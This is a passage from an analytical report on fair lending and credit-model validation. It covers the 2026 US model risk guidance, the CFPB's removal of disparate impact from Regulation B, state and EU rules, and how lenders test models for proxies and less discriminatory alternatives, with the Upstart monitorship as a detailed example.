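| Meaning of "model risk" | Adverse consequences, such as financial loss, poor decisions or damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
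| Conceptual soundness | Review of theory, variables and data, with sensitivity analysis where appropriate | Review of design, assumptions and data; interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than theory |
| Outcomes analysis | Predictions against actual results | Predictions against actual results |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
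| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside its scope |
| Fair lending | No mention | No mention |

The reference to interpretability measures is the most relevant addition. It gives banks a reason to use methods such as feature attribution on machine-learning models whose theory is hard to evaluate. But a validator could follow this advice by listing the features that matter most across all applicants, without checking whether they differ by group. For the lender with two rules, such a list would show that income and credit history matter equally overall, even though they don't matter equally within either group.

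The narrower definition of model risk goes against what some critics wanted. When the agencies asked for comments on banks' use of AI in 2021, the Lawyers' Committee (2021), a civil rights organisation, asked them to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers in the definition, as well as losses to the bank. That would have made checking for discrimination part of the validator's job. The 2011 definition could have included such outcomes, since it covered adverse consequences in general.

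The new guidance also has a weaker effect on banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. If a language model supplies an income stability figure to an ordinary scoring model, the guidance covers only the scoring model. A validator should still check whether the figure is reliable, because the agencies list input quality as a source of model risk. The agencies leave banks to determine suitable controls for the language model under their own risk management.

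The OCC announced the change in a notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including both of these kinds. The notice also withdrew several older documents, two of which dealt with discrimination in credit models.

### What the OCC had said about separate rules

The older of the two, the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), stated in an appendix on fair lending that a bank may not divide applicants by a prohibited characteristic and score them on separate scorecards, even if each scorecard is statistically valid. It made only a limited exception, for age. A bank could use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, because different facts might predict repayment for young people.

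The ban also covered close proxies. For example, the OCC warned that a bank would face close scrutiny and possibly legal challenges if it used a separate scorecard for people whose main language is Spanish, who are likely to be Hispanic. The warning did not depend on whether the two scorecards led to different approval rates.

In this bulletin, the OCC objected to different rules for different groups long before the recent research on explanations. A lender that scores men on income and women on credit history is using two scorecards, and equal approvals wouldn't have excused it. The divided city is a harder case because its decision tree is a single model, though it works much like two scorecards. The OCC's reasoning seems to apply, although the bulletin doesn't cover models that create their own segments.

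Elsewhere, the same bulletin made this kind of problem harder to find. The OCC reasoned that if a bank relies entirely on credit scores, two applicants with different scores aren't in a similar position, so giving them different results isn't disparate treatment. Examiners therefore concentrated on what people did outside the model, such as helping only some applicants improve their applications or overriding only some applicants' scores. This makes sense if the score measures everyone in the same way. But if the model scores two people differently because of a proxy for their group, using the scores to decide whether they are similar treats the proxy's effect as a legitimate difference between them.

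In the bulletin, the OCC also said it would accept an individual variable as a business necessity if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. Late payments easily meet both conditions, but the second would be harder to meet for a variable that predicts default for reasons nobody can explain. The OCC also told banks to avoid variables that have little influence on the score but significantly disadvantage a protected group.

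The other document was the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet for examiners. In it, the OCC warned that a complex model can obscure the source of bias, and that interactions between variables can cause unintended effects even when no single variable is biased. The OCC wanted banks to have ways to check that AI gives "sound, fair, and unbiased results". The booklet, unlike SR 11-7, provided some official basis for linking model risk with disparate impact, but it treated discrimination as one of many risks rather than as the main test of a model.

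The OCC gave no fair lending reason for withdrawing either document. In its notice, it describes the 1997 bulletin only as a discussion of credit score modelling practices. Separate scorecards by race or sex remain illegal under ECOA, but national banks no longer have this explanation of why a statistically valid model can still break the law.

### How fair lending examinations changed

For years, federal examiners looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A 2009 appendix to the interagency procedures that the FDIC publishes has one part on disparate treatment "in the application of" credit scoring programmes and another on disparate impact and scoring algorithms. Judging by these headings, examiners looked for disparate treatment mainly in how staff used a score and for disparate impact in the score itself.

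The CFPB went further near the end of the Biden administration. A January 2025 edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* described examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. Examiners used publicly available software to build alternative models, some of which seemed to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. The CFPB told lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives themselves. It was also concerned that some models had more than a thousand inputs, which makes proxies hard to find.

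These examinations began with a disparity, so they wouldn't have caught a model that used different rules for different groups but approved the same share of each. The concern about proxies was broader, because an input can act as a proxy even when approval rates are equal.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The OCC removed it from its examinations in July, and the FDIC made a similar change in August. The online version of the OCC's examiners' booklet, *Fair Lending* (2023), still shows the old passages struck through. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the OCC also deferred upcoming fair lending examinations.

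Removing disparate impact affects automated lending more than lending by people. An examiner can still ask why a loan officer made an exception for one applicant and not another. But if a computer makes every decision without using protected characteristics as inputs, an examiner has much less to look at under disparate treatment alone.

### The 2026 rule and the argument about ECOA

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to lenders' judgements of creditworthiness. The CFPB replaced this with a statement that ECOA does not provide for such a test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports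 that industry commenters and some policy groups supported the proposal, partly because it would reduce regulatory burdens.

The CFPB's main reason is the wording of ECOA, which forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws, unlike ECOA, contain phrases about the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB accepted that people had relied on the old interpretation, but considered it more important for the regulation to match the statute.

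NCLC replies that the Supreme Court's leading employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), also involved a ban on discrimination on the basis of race. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA shows that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. Congress later amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test, and in 1994 federal agencies jointly recognised disparate impact claims under ECOA. On this view, the CFPB's position implies that regulators of both parties misread the Act for fifty years.

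The CFPB has the stronger argument from the text, because ECOA lacks the phrase about effects that was important to the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision. The critics have much stronger evidence of what Congress meant in 1976. The outcome probably depends on how much weight judges give that history when the statute doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Judges therefore don't have to follow either the CFPB's new interpretation or the one the agencies previously agreed on.

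The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the rule. According to NCLC, the alliance argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB made several mistakes in adopting it. For instance, the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and didn't convene a panel to consider the effects on small businesses. The alliance also disputes the acting director's authority to issue the rule, but it didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. A ruling on procedure alone could restore the old regulation without settling what ECOA means.

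Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes disparate impact as statistical analysis for identifying discriminatory lending, which conflates a legal theory with a method. An agency that has given up the theory can still compare approval rates when it suspects that a lender is deliberately treating people differently. A large gap wouldn't prove the case, but examiners could use it to decide where to look.

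### Where outcome tests still matter

The Fair Housing Act is the main federal reason for a lender to keep testing. It covers loans to buy, build or repair a home and loans secured by one, such as home equity lines of credit. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. Repeal wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so borrowers could still bring disparate impact claims. However, they would have to rely more on court decisions for how to prove a claim, and individual borrowers rarely have the data to compare a lender's approval rates across groups.

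State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and student loans. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes allow disparate impact claims. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that lending decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland amended its fair housing laws to add protections against policies with a discriminatory effect.

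These laws make a lender liable for an unjustified disparity. They generally don't require lenders to calculate an AIR, but the liability gives a lender a strong reason to look for disparities before somebody else does. A national lender that uses one model everywhere will probably have to meet the standard of the strictest states.

A Massachusetts case shows how a state can enforce such a standard. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general about its underwriting. Earnest's model used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which former students of the applicant's college defaulted on their loans. The attorney general alleged that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate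 impact. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused certain applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement requires Earnest to set up a system of fair lending tests and internal controls for its AI models.

The two allegations about inputs call for different evidence. Anybody who reads the immigration rule can see what it does, so a tester doesn't need to compare approval rates to find it. The cohort default rate looks neutral and may help predict repayment, so a tester has to compare results with and without it to find out whether it harms a group. How the model uses the rate also matters, because it penalises applicants for the repayment records of other people who went to their college. Earnest settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the lender could have justified using the rate.

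### Does a focus on intent make evidence about reasoning more useful?

Under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion violates ECOA only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. An outcome test alone can't establish this. Evidence about how a model works comes closer, because it can show which input acts as the proxy and how it affects the model's output.

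Suppose a lender adds applicants' neighbourhoods to its model. A matched-pair test shows that the model refuses many people in one area but would approve people with the same finances in another. If the lender's records show that neighbourhood made the model much more accurate, the lender has an innocent explanation. If accuracy barely changed, the lender will find it harder to explain why it wanted the variable. The case against the lender becomes strong if emails show that somebody chose the variable to keep certain people out.

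The emails matter most in this example because the legal question is now what somebody meant the model to do, and no analysis of the finished model can distinguish a deliberate proxy from an accidental one. Records of how the lender built the model are therefore likely to be at least as valuable as feature attributions. Validation already produces many of these records, because both versions of the model risk guidance encourage banks to document their choices.

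The word "applied" could widen the rule a little. A developer might add a variable innocently, and a manager might later keep it because of whom it excludes. The lender may then have applied the proxy with a forbidden intention, even though it didn't design the proxy with one.

The word "advantaging" adds to the legal risk of training a model to equalise approvals. If a lender searching for a less discriminatory alternative adds an input that identifies members of a disadvantaged group, it has arguably designed a proxy to advantage them. Dropping an unnecessary input that harms the group seems much safer. For loans other than mortgages, the CFPB has removed the main federal reason to search for alternatives, but lenders that search in the wrong way still face a risk. A lender may also still need to reduce disparities under state law.

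NCLC notes that the rule didn't change the section of Regulation B on adverse action notices, so lenders must still tell refused applicants why they were refused, whether or not anyone can prove intent to discriminate.

### Britain and the European Union

British law still covers both kinds of discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender can be liable for indirect discrimination if a practice it applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Like a disparate impact claim, an indirect discrimination claim is poorly suited to a model that gives both groups equal results.

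The closest British counterpart to SR 26-2 is SS1/23, which sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority expects from banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It took effect in May 2024. Like the American guidance, it is mainly about the safety of the bank. But the regulator also expects banks to show that the data used to develop a model contain no inappropriate bias, and SS1/23 lists explainability among the factors for judging a model's complexity. A bank could meet these expectations without comparing the model's reasons across groups.

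Some other British documents are not rules, though they are sometimes quoted as if they were. DP5/22, which the Bank of England and two regulators published in October 2022, discusses bias and explainability in AI at length, but it is a discussion paper written to collect opinions and placed no new duties on lenders. The Financial Conduct Authority has also published research on bias in machine learning, which is useful background but not a requirement. Tripathy and Buckmann's proposal to test the internal numbers of language models is also useful background, but it comes from a Bank of England staff study, which doesn't set the Bank's policy.

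The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when other data isn't enough and strict safeguards are in place. Many American lenders can only estimate such data.

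However, Article 10 is mainly about data and sets no limit on differences in approval rates or explanations. Accurate and representative data might pass the examination, but a flexible model trained on them could still learn a different rule for each group.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need weren't ready. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. An applicant who is refused credit could use this right to learn why, but would need other applicants' explanations to find out whether the lender judged them all by the same rule.

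## What do validators and fair lending teams do beyond comparing outcomes?

Lenders rarely publish how they check their models, and supervisors keep fair lending examinations confidential. The best public account of this work is the June 2026 interview study by Black and colleagues. They approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each. They asked engineers about techniques and metrics, lawyers about how disparate impact law shaped the testing, and regulators about what they had seen firms do.

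The researchers found many of the interviewees through their own contacts, and none came from a small lender or a state regulator. People describing their own employer's compliance work may make it sound better than it is. The study shows that certain practices exist, but not how common they are. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so some firms may have changed their practices since.

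### Sorting models and reviewing their inputs

Firms usually start by rating each model's risk, which determines how deeply they test it. Models that set approvals or prices get the highest ratings.

Reviewers then screen the model's inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, and ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator had seen firms sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Modellers can't use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit.

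This review would catch a lender that gave its model the applicant's sex. It would probably also catch the use of address in the divided city, where one group lives in the east and the other in the west. But two harmless-looking inputs can reveal group when a model combines them. Suppose that in each group, half the people rent and half own, and half live north of a river and half south. In group A, everyone in the north rents and everyone in the south owns. In group B, the reverse is true. Neither input correlates with group, but together they identify it perfectly, and a decision tree could use them to apply a different rule to each group.

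Real inputs are seldom this neat, but a model with hundreds of them can combine them in many ways. Some firms don't even review the list of inputs. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that his or her firm often saw little value in statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because the firm wasn't sure what it would change.

### Comparing predictions with past defaults

Another lawyer described a check that goes beyond approval rates, in which the firm compares each group's past default rate with the rate the model predicts. Suppose 6 per cent of white borrowers and 9 per cent of Black borrowers defaulted. If the model predicts about the same rates, the firm considers its fair lending risk low. If it predicts 6 and 12 per cent, the model is exaggerating the difference, and the firm has a reason to investigate.

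This check can reveal a model that overstates one group's risk, but the past default rates cover only people who got loans. The check also compares only averages. In the example of the lender that judges group A on income and group B on credit history, about 19 per cent of each group would default. A model could predict that average correctly for both groups while using only income for group A and only credit history for group B.

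### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A firm that finds a large enough disparity may search for an alternative. Most of the people who discussed this with Black and colleagues described "drop-one" analysis. The tester removes one input, retrains the model, records its accuracy and disparity, puts the input back and moves on to the next. With made-up figures, the results might look like this:

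| Model | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.760 | 0.82 |
| Without length of credit history | 0.741 | 0.90 |
| Without home ownership | 0.757 | 0.86 |
| Without recent credit inquiries | 0.759 | 0.82 |

A lender that accepts a 1 per cent loss of performance needs an AUC of at least 0.752. It would choose the model without home ownership, which raises the AIR to 0.86. The model without length of credit history has a better AIR, but its AUC is too low even for a lender that accepts a 2 per cent loss.

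Drop-one analysis suits a short scorecard. In a large model, other inputs often carry the same information as the one removed, so dropping it changes little. One engineer called drop-one analysis "an old school method" that no longer works. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by the financial technology research nonprofit FinRegLab, supports this view. It tested whether explanation tools could help lenders build fairer models. Dropping the features that the tools identified as causes of a disparity did not produce less discriminatory models, and often made performance much worse. Automated tools that search across many models did better.

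A few firms in the interview study run such searches, training thousands of candidates. The steps are roughly these:

1. The lender measures the current model's performance and disparities, and decides how much performance it is willing to lose, typically 1 to 2 per cent.
2. Software changes the set of inputs, the way the lender constructs them, and the training settings known as hyperparameters, such as how many questions a decision tree may ask.
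3. It trains a model for each combination, without using anyone's group as an input.
4. Testers measure each candidate's performance and use estimated group labels to calculate its disparities.
5. They discard candidates that lose too much performance and choose the one with the smallest disparity.

With 50 inputs, drop-one analysis tests 50 models, but the inputs have more than a quadrillion possible subsets. Even a search through thousands covers a tiny fraction of them, so the software has to choose which to try. A lender should also test the best model it finds on fresh data, because the top result out of thousands will partly reflect luck.

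Legal staff at one engineer's firm accepted this approach because the search used demographic data only to measure the finished candidate models. Many firms avoid methods that use the data during training because they fear this would count as disparate treatment. Another engineer's firm did use a debiasing method based on adversarial networks and found it far more effective than dropping variables.

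A search can also help one group while harming another. Engineers told Black and colleagues that they struggled to reduce disparities for every protected group at once. Because the search compares models only on performance and disparity, it can select one that applies different rules to different groups.

### Why some lenders accept no loss of performance

A former regulator described several companies as "0 change", meaning they would not accept an alternative that performed any worse. The companies defended this by citing profit. In the drop-one example, such a lender would keep the original model because all three alternatives have a lower AUC.

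Some modellers treat very small differences in predictive performance as important. One interviewee described modellers who refused to consider an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because their current model had a KS of 0.5. KS is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who fall below that score. Another interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

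The law does not rule out this position. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally effective". The housing department's 2013 rule required only that the alternative serve the lender's legitimate interests, and courts have used both kinds of wording. No regulator has set a numerical standard, though several practitioners wanted one.

The strict position is harder to defend when the same lender tolerates larger losses in performance elsewhere. One interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent over time before they retrain it. If a loss of that size doesn't matter for the safety of the bank, the interviewee asked, why should it matter when the purpose is to reduce a disparity? A lender might answer that it accepts gradual decline because rebuilding a model is expensive, whereas choosing the weaker of two new models saves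 nothing. But this doesn't explain why a loss of 0.000001 should rule out a model.

The fair lending team usually only advises, and business executives decide whether a fairer model is worth its cost. One engineer said that many institutions search for a better model mainly so they can show the regulator that they looked.

### What the builders may see

Some banks have partial ways around the firewall that keeps demographic data from their modellers. One lawyer's bank gives modellers an automatic bias estimator, which lets them do some disparate impact analysis without seeing anyone's race or ethnicity. The bank limits how often they can use it, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could start to infer the demographic data.

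A limit like this restricts what the modellers can diagnose. Dropping each of 50 inputs in turn takes 50 runs, and checking whether two inputs work together as a proxy takes more. At other firms, one team now finishes building the best model it can before testing it for disparate impact. This keeps the two tasks separate while letting the people who understand the model see the results. Black and colleagues found that firms were moving slowly towards this arrangement.

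### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of such testing concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess loan applications for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with outside statisticians.

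Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to the same racial minority. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 per cent above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

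This rule explicitly treats colleges differently, and Upstart adopted it to prevent a disadvantage. A test that checks only for different rules would flag it, and someone would then have to judge whether the reason was good. Relman Colfax didn't measure the effect of the change.

### Testing Upstart's inputs for proxies

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes a test for proxies that goes further than a list of red and green variables. The monitor trained two simpler "surrogate" models to predict each borrower's race from all of Upstart's inputs together, then compared their predictions with random guesses based only on the size of each group. Relman Colfax repeated the test for sex and age in a 2022 report with the same title. The table shows F1 scores, which are higher for better predictions.

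| Characteristic predicted | Random guesses | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor concluded that the inputs predicted age well but added little for race or sex. The race result is fairly reassuring because a random forest, which combines many decision trees, can detect some combinations of inputs that predict race. But the race labels were BISG estimates, and errors in them would make race look harder to predict. The conclusion about sex is more debatable because the monitor gave no threshold for a meaningful improvement, and 0.748 is noticeably higher than 0.649.

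Next, the monitor ranked the inputs by how well each on its own predicted the protected characteristic. Several stood out for age but none for race or sex. This is common in credit models because many inputs measure lengths of time. To find out whether these inputs mattered only because they revealed age, the monitor trained Upstart's model on borrowers under 62 and then on borrowers 62 or over, each time with and without the inputs. They made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one of the age groups, so the monitor concluded that they weren't working solely as proxies for age.

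A variable can pass this test by improving predictions only slightly within each group. In the divided city, everyone in group A lives in the east and everyone in group B lives in the west, so address adds nothing to a model trained on either group alone, and the test would flag it. But if people on certain streets repaid slightly more often, address would improve both single-group models a little and pass, even though the full model also used it to switch between two rules.

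Relman Colfax also acknowledged that the surrogate models don't show whether a machine-learning model has combined inputs during training into new variables that act as proxies. The monitor therefore could not rule out such proxies in Upstart's model. It suggested that Upstart weigh this risk, and the possibility of using a more interpretable model, against the benefits of its existing one.

Upstart adopted a version of the proxy test. It also documented its policy of capping time-related inputs, so that the model treats all values above the cap the same. For example, if a lender caps account age at 120 months, a 40-year-old account counts the same as a 10-year-old one. Upstart followed the monitor's advice to tighten the cap for less traditional inputs, such as the year an applicant graduated.

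### When is an alternative good enough?

The monitor found an AIR below 0.90 for Black applicants in data from 2021 and again in early 2022, but no price gap above its threshold. The two results are linked because Upstart's system refuses applicants whose calculated interest rate is above the highest rate any eligible lender allows. If two banks use the same model, the one with the lower maximum rate will therefore tend to show larger approval gaps and smaller price gaps.

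The monitor then searched through combinations of inputs and hyperparameters. Its 2022 report concentrates on two of the resulting models:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Effect on AIR for Black applicants | Improves | Improves more, to at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

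The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, so they tend to make any model with different predictions look worse. When the monitor compared only how well the models identified borrowers who defaulted, Model 2 did as well as the existing one.

The monitor measured how much the existing model's error varied between test samples to decide how much extra error was acceptable. It calculated a margin of 10 points either side of the average, within which the average error would fall about 68 per cent of the time. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it chose the model, so an alternative inside the margin should serve the business equally well. Model 2 fell inside the margin, but Model 4 did not. Upstart had already updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended the method for future models rather than Model 2 itself.

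Upstart rejected the monitor's method and instead compares two models on the same test samples, measuring the difference directly. Suppose the existing model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 points on five samples, and an alternative has errors of 84, 94, 104, 114 and 124. Under the monitor's method, the existing model's average is 100 with a margin of about 7 points, so the alternative's average of 104 is acceptable. But the alternative did worse by 4 points on every sample, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate.

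Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. But the legal question is whether the difference matters, and a small difference can be consistent without mattering to the business. The monitor's margin doesn't show whether the difference matters either, because it depends partly on how the tester sets up the samples. By the monitor's calculation, using 15 samples instead of five would cut the margin from 10 points to about 5. A limit based on money lost would be a more direct test, if the lender could estimate the loss without assuming that its current model is right.

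One experiment supports the monitor's view that small differences may not last. It compared two models trained on older loans. The less discriminatory model had an error 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period. On later loans, the gap was only 0.4 points, and the less discriminatory model did better on two of five samples. However, the monitor chose which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans, which may have helped the less discriminatory model.

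The two sides never agreed, though Relman Colfax (2024) reports in the final report of the series that Upstart adopted nearly all of its other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever an AIR falls below 0.90. Relman Colfax also warns that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model exactly, and that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

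Upstart planned to use adversarial debiasing when an AIR fell below 0.80. Training for equal outcomes can push a model towards using proxies, as the hair-length experiment showed. The monitor didn't validate Upstart's technique, so the public record doesn't show whether it had this effect.

### Comparing accuracy and explanations by group

Some lenders compare accuracy by group. Upstart tests whether its model overpredicts defaults for a protected group relative to the comparison group, and the lawyer's check against past default rates has a similar purpose. Relman Colfax said it would reject an alternative model if its risk predictions were meaningfully less accurate for another protected group. But it never ran this check on Model 2, because Upstart had already moved to a newer model.

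There is little public evidence that lenders routinely compare explanations by group. The clearest example is a single check in the Upstart monitorship. One category of non-credit inputs could not be capped, so Upstart used the attribution method SHAP to compare how much these inputs contributed to the scores of applicants under 62 and those 62 or older. In a sample of 100,000 applicants, the average and median contributions were nearly identical for the two groups. The monitor took this as further evidence that the inputs were not acting solely as proxies for age.

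An input can have the same average SHAP contribution in two groups even when the model uses it very differently in each. For the lender that judges group A on income and group B on history, SHAP values calculated against all applicants are +0.375 for a high income and −0.375 for a low income in group A. In group B, they are +0.125 and −0.125. Half of each group has a high income, so the average is zero in both groups, even though income matters three times as much in group A. Comparing the average size of the contributions, ignoring their signs, would reveal the difference.

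Black and colleagues don't describe any firm that compares explanations by group. Their published interview questions don't ask about it, so some firms may do it without mentioning it. But the interviews suggest that lenders have had little reason to make this comparison. Several people said regulators' examinations drove their work, and one lawyer said the firm wouldn't do its fair lending review at all without the legal risk. An engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex, and showed little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

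Many lenders already have much of what they need to compare a model's reasons across groups. They calculate the reasons given in refusal notices, and their fair lending staff estimate applicants' race and sex. If a firewall separates these two sets of data, someone outside the modelling team would have to combine them.
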